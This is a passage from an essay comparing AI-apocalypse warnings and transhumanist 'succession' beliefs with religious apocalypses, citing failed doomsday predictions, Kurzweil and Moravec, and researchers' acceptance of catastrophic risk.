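| A better world comes afterwards | Only if people solve alignment, and not everyone who warns wants it | Yes |
| Believers may escape death | Not part of the argument | Sometimes, by uploading their minds |
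| The end fulfils a purpose | No | Often, as a step in cosmic evolution |
| People should try to prevent it | Yes | No |

The promise of a better world is ancient. Value the Markets' *AI Apocalypse?*, a reprinted Associated Press story, explains that "apocalypse" comes from the Greek for revelation, and that ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses encouraged people in hard times. Talk of immortality is also easy to find. The Immanent Frame's *The Future of the Religious Past* (2026) describes Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec as speaking of "technologies of salvation", and quotes a Silicon Valley programmer who expected to become a god.

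Sceptics often use the comparison to dismiss the warnings. Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse* sets them beside a list of more than 200 dated predictions of the end of the world. The list can only contain failed predictions, because nobody would have survived to record a correct one. Many of the prophets also relied on scripture or numerology, so their failures are weak evidence against an argument based on how engineers train AI. The list is a better reason to distrust exact dates, such as Yudkowsky's past prediction that the Singularity would come in 2025.

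A belief can resemble a religious one and still be true. Nuclear war would resemble a religious apocalypse, with fire from the sky and a ruined Earth, but the danger is real. Brennan adds that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and sees nothing sinister in that. The comparison with religion is more troubling for succession doctrines, because some of them hold that people should accept being replaced for the sake of a cosmic purpose, and no experiment could show that the universe has one.

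Religious hope may also help explain why people build something they fear. Gebru and Torres note that prominent figures who warn of catastrophe still think the potential benefits are worth the risk. Roon, the OpenAI researcher, wrote in February 2026 that "we all mostly believe" machine intelligence could bring a "heavenly golden age despite the downside risks". Someone who expects heaven might accept a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, while someone who expects only a profitable product has little reason to. The believer would also be accepting that risk on behalf of billions of people who don't share the faith.
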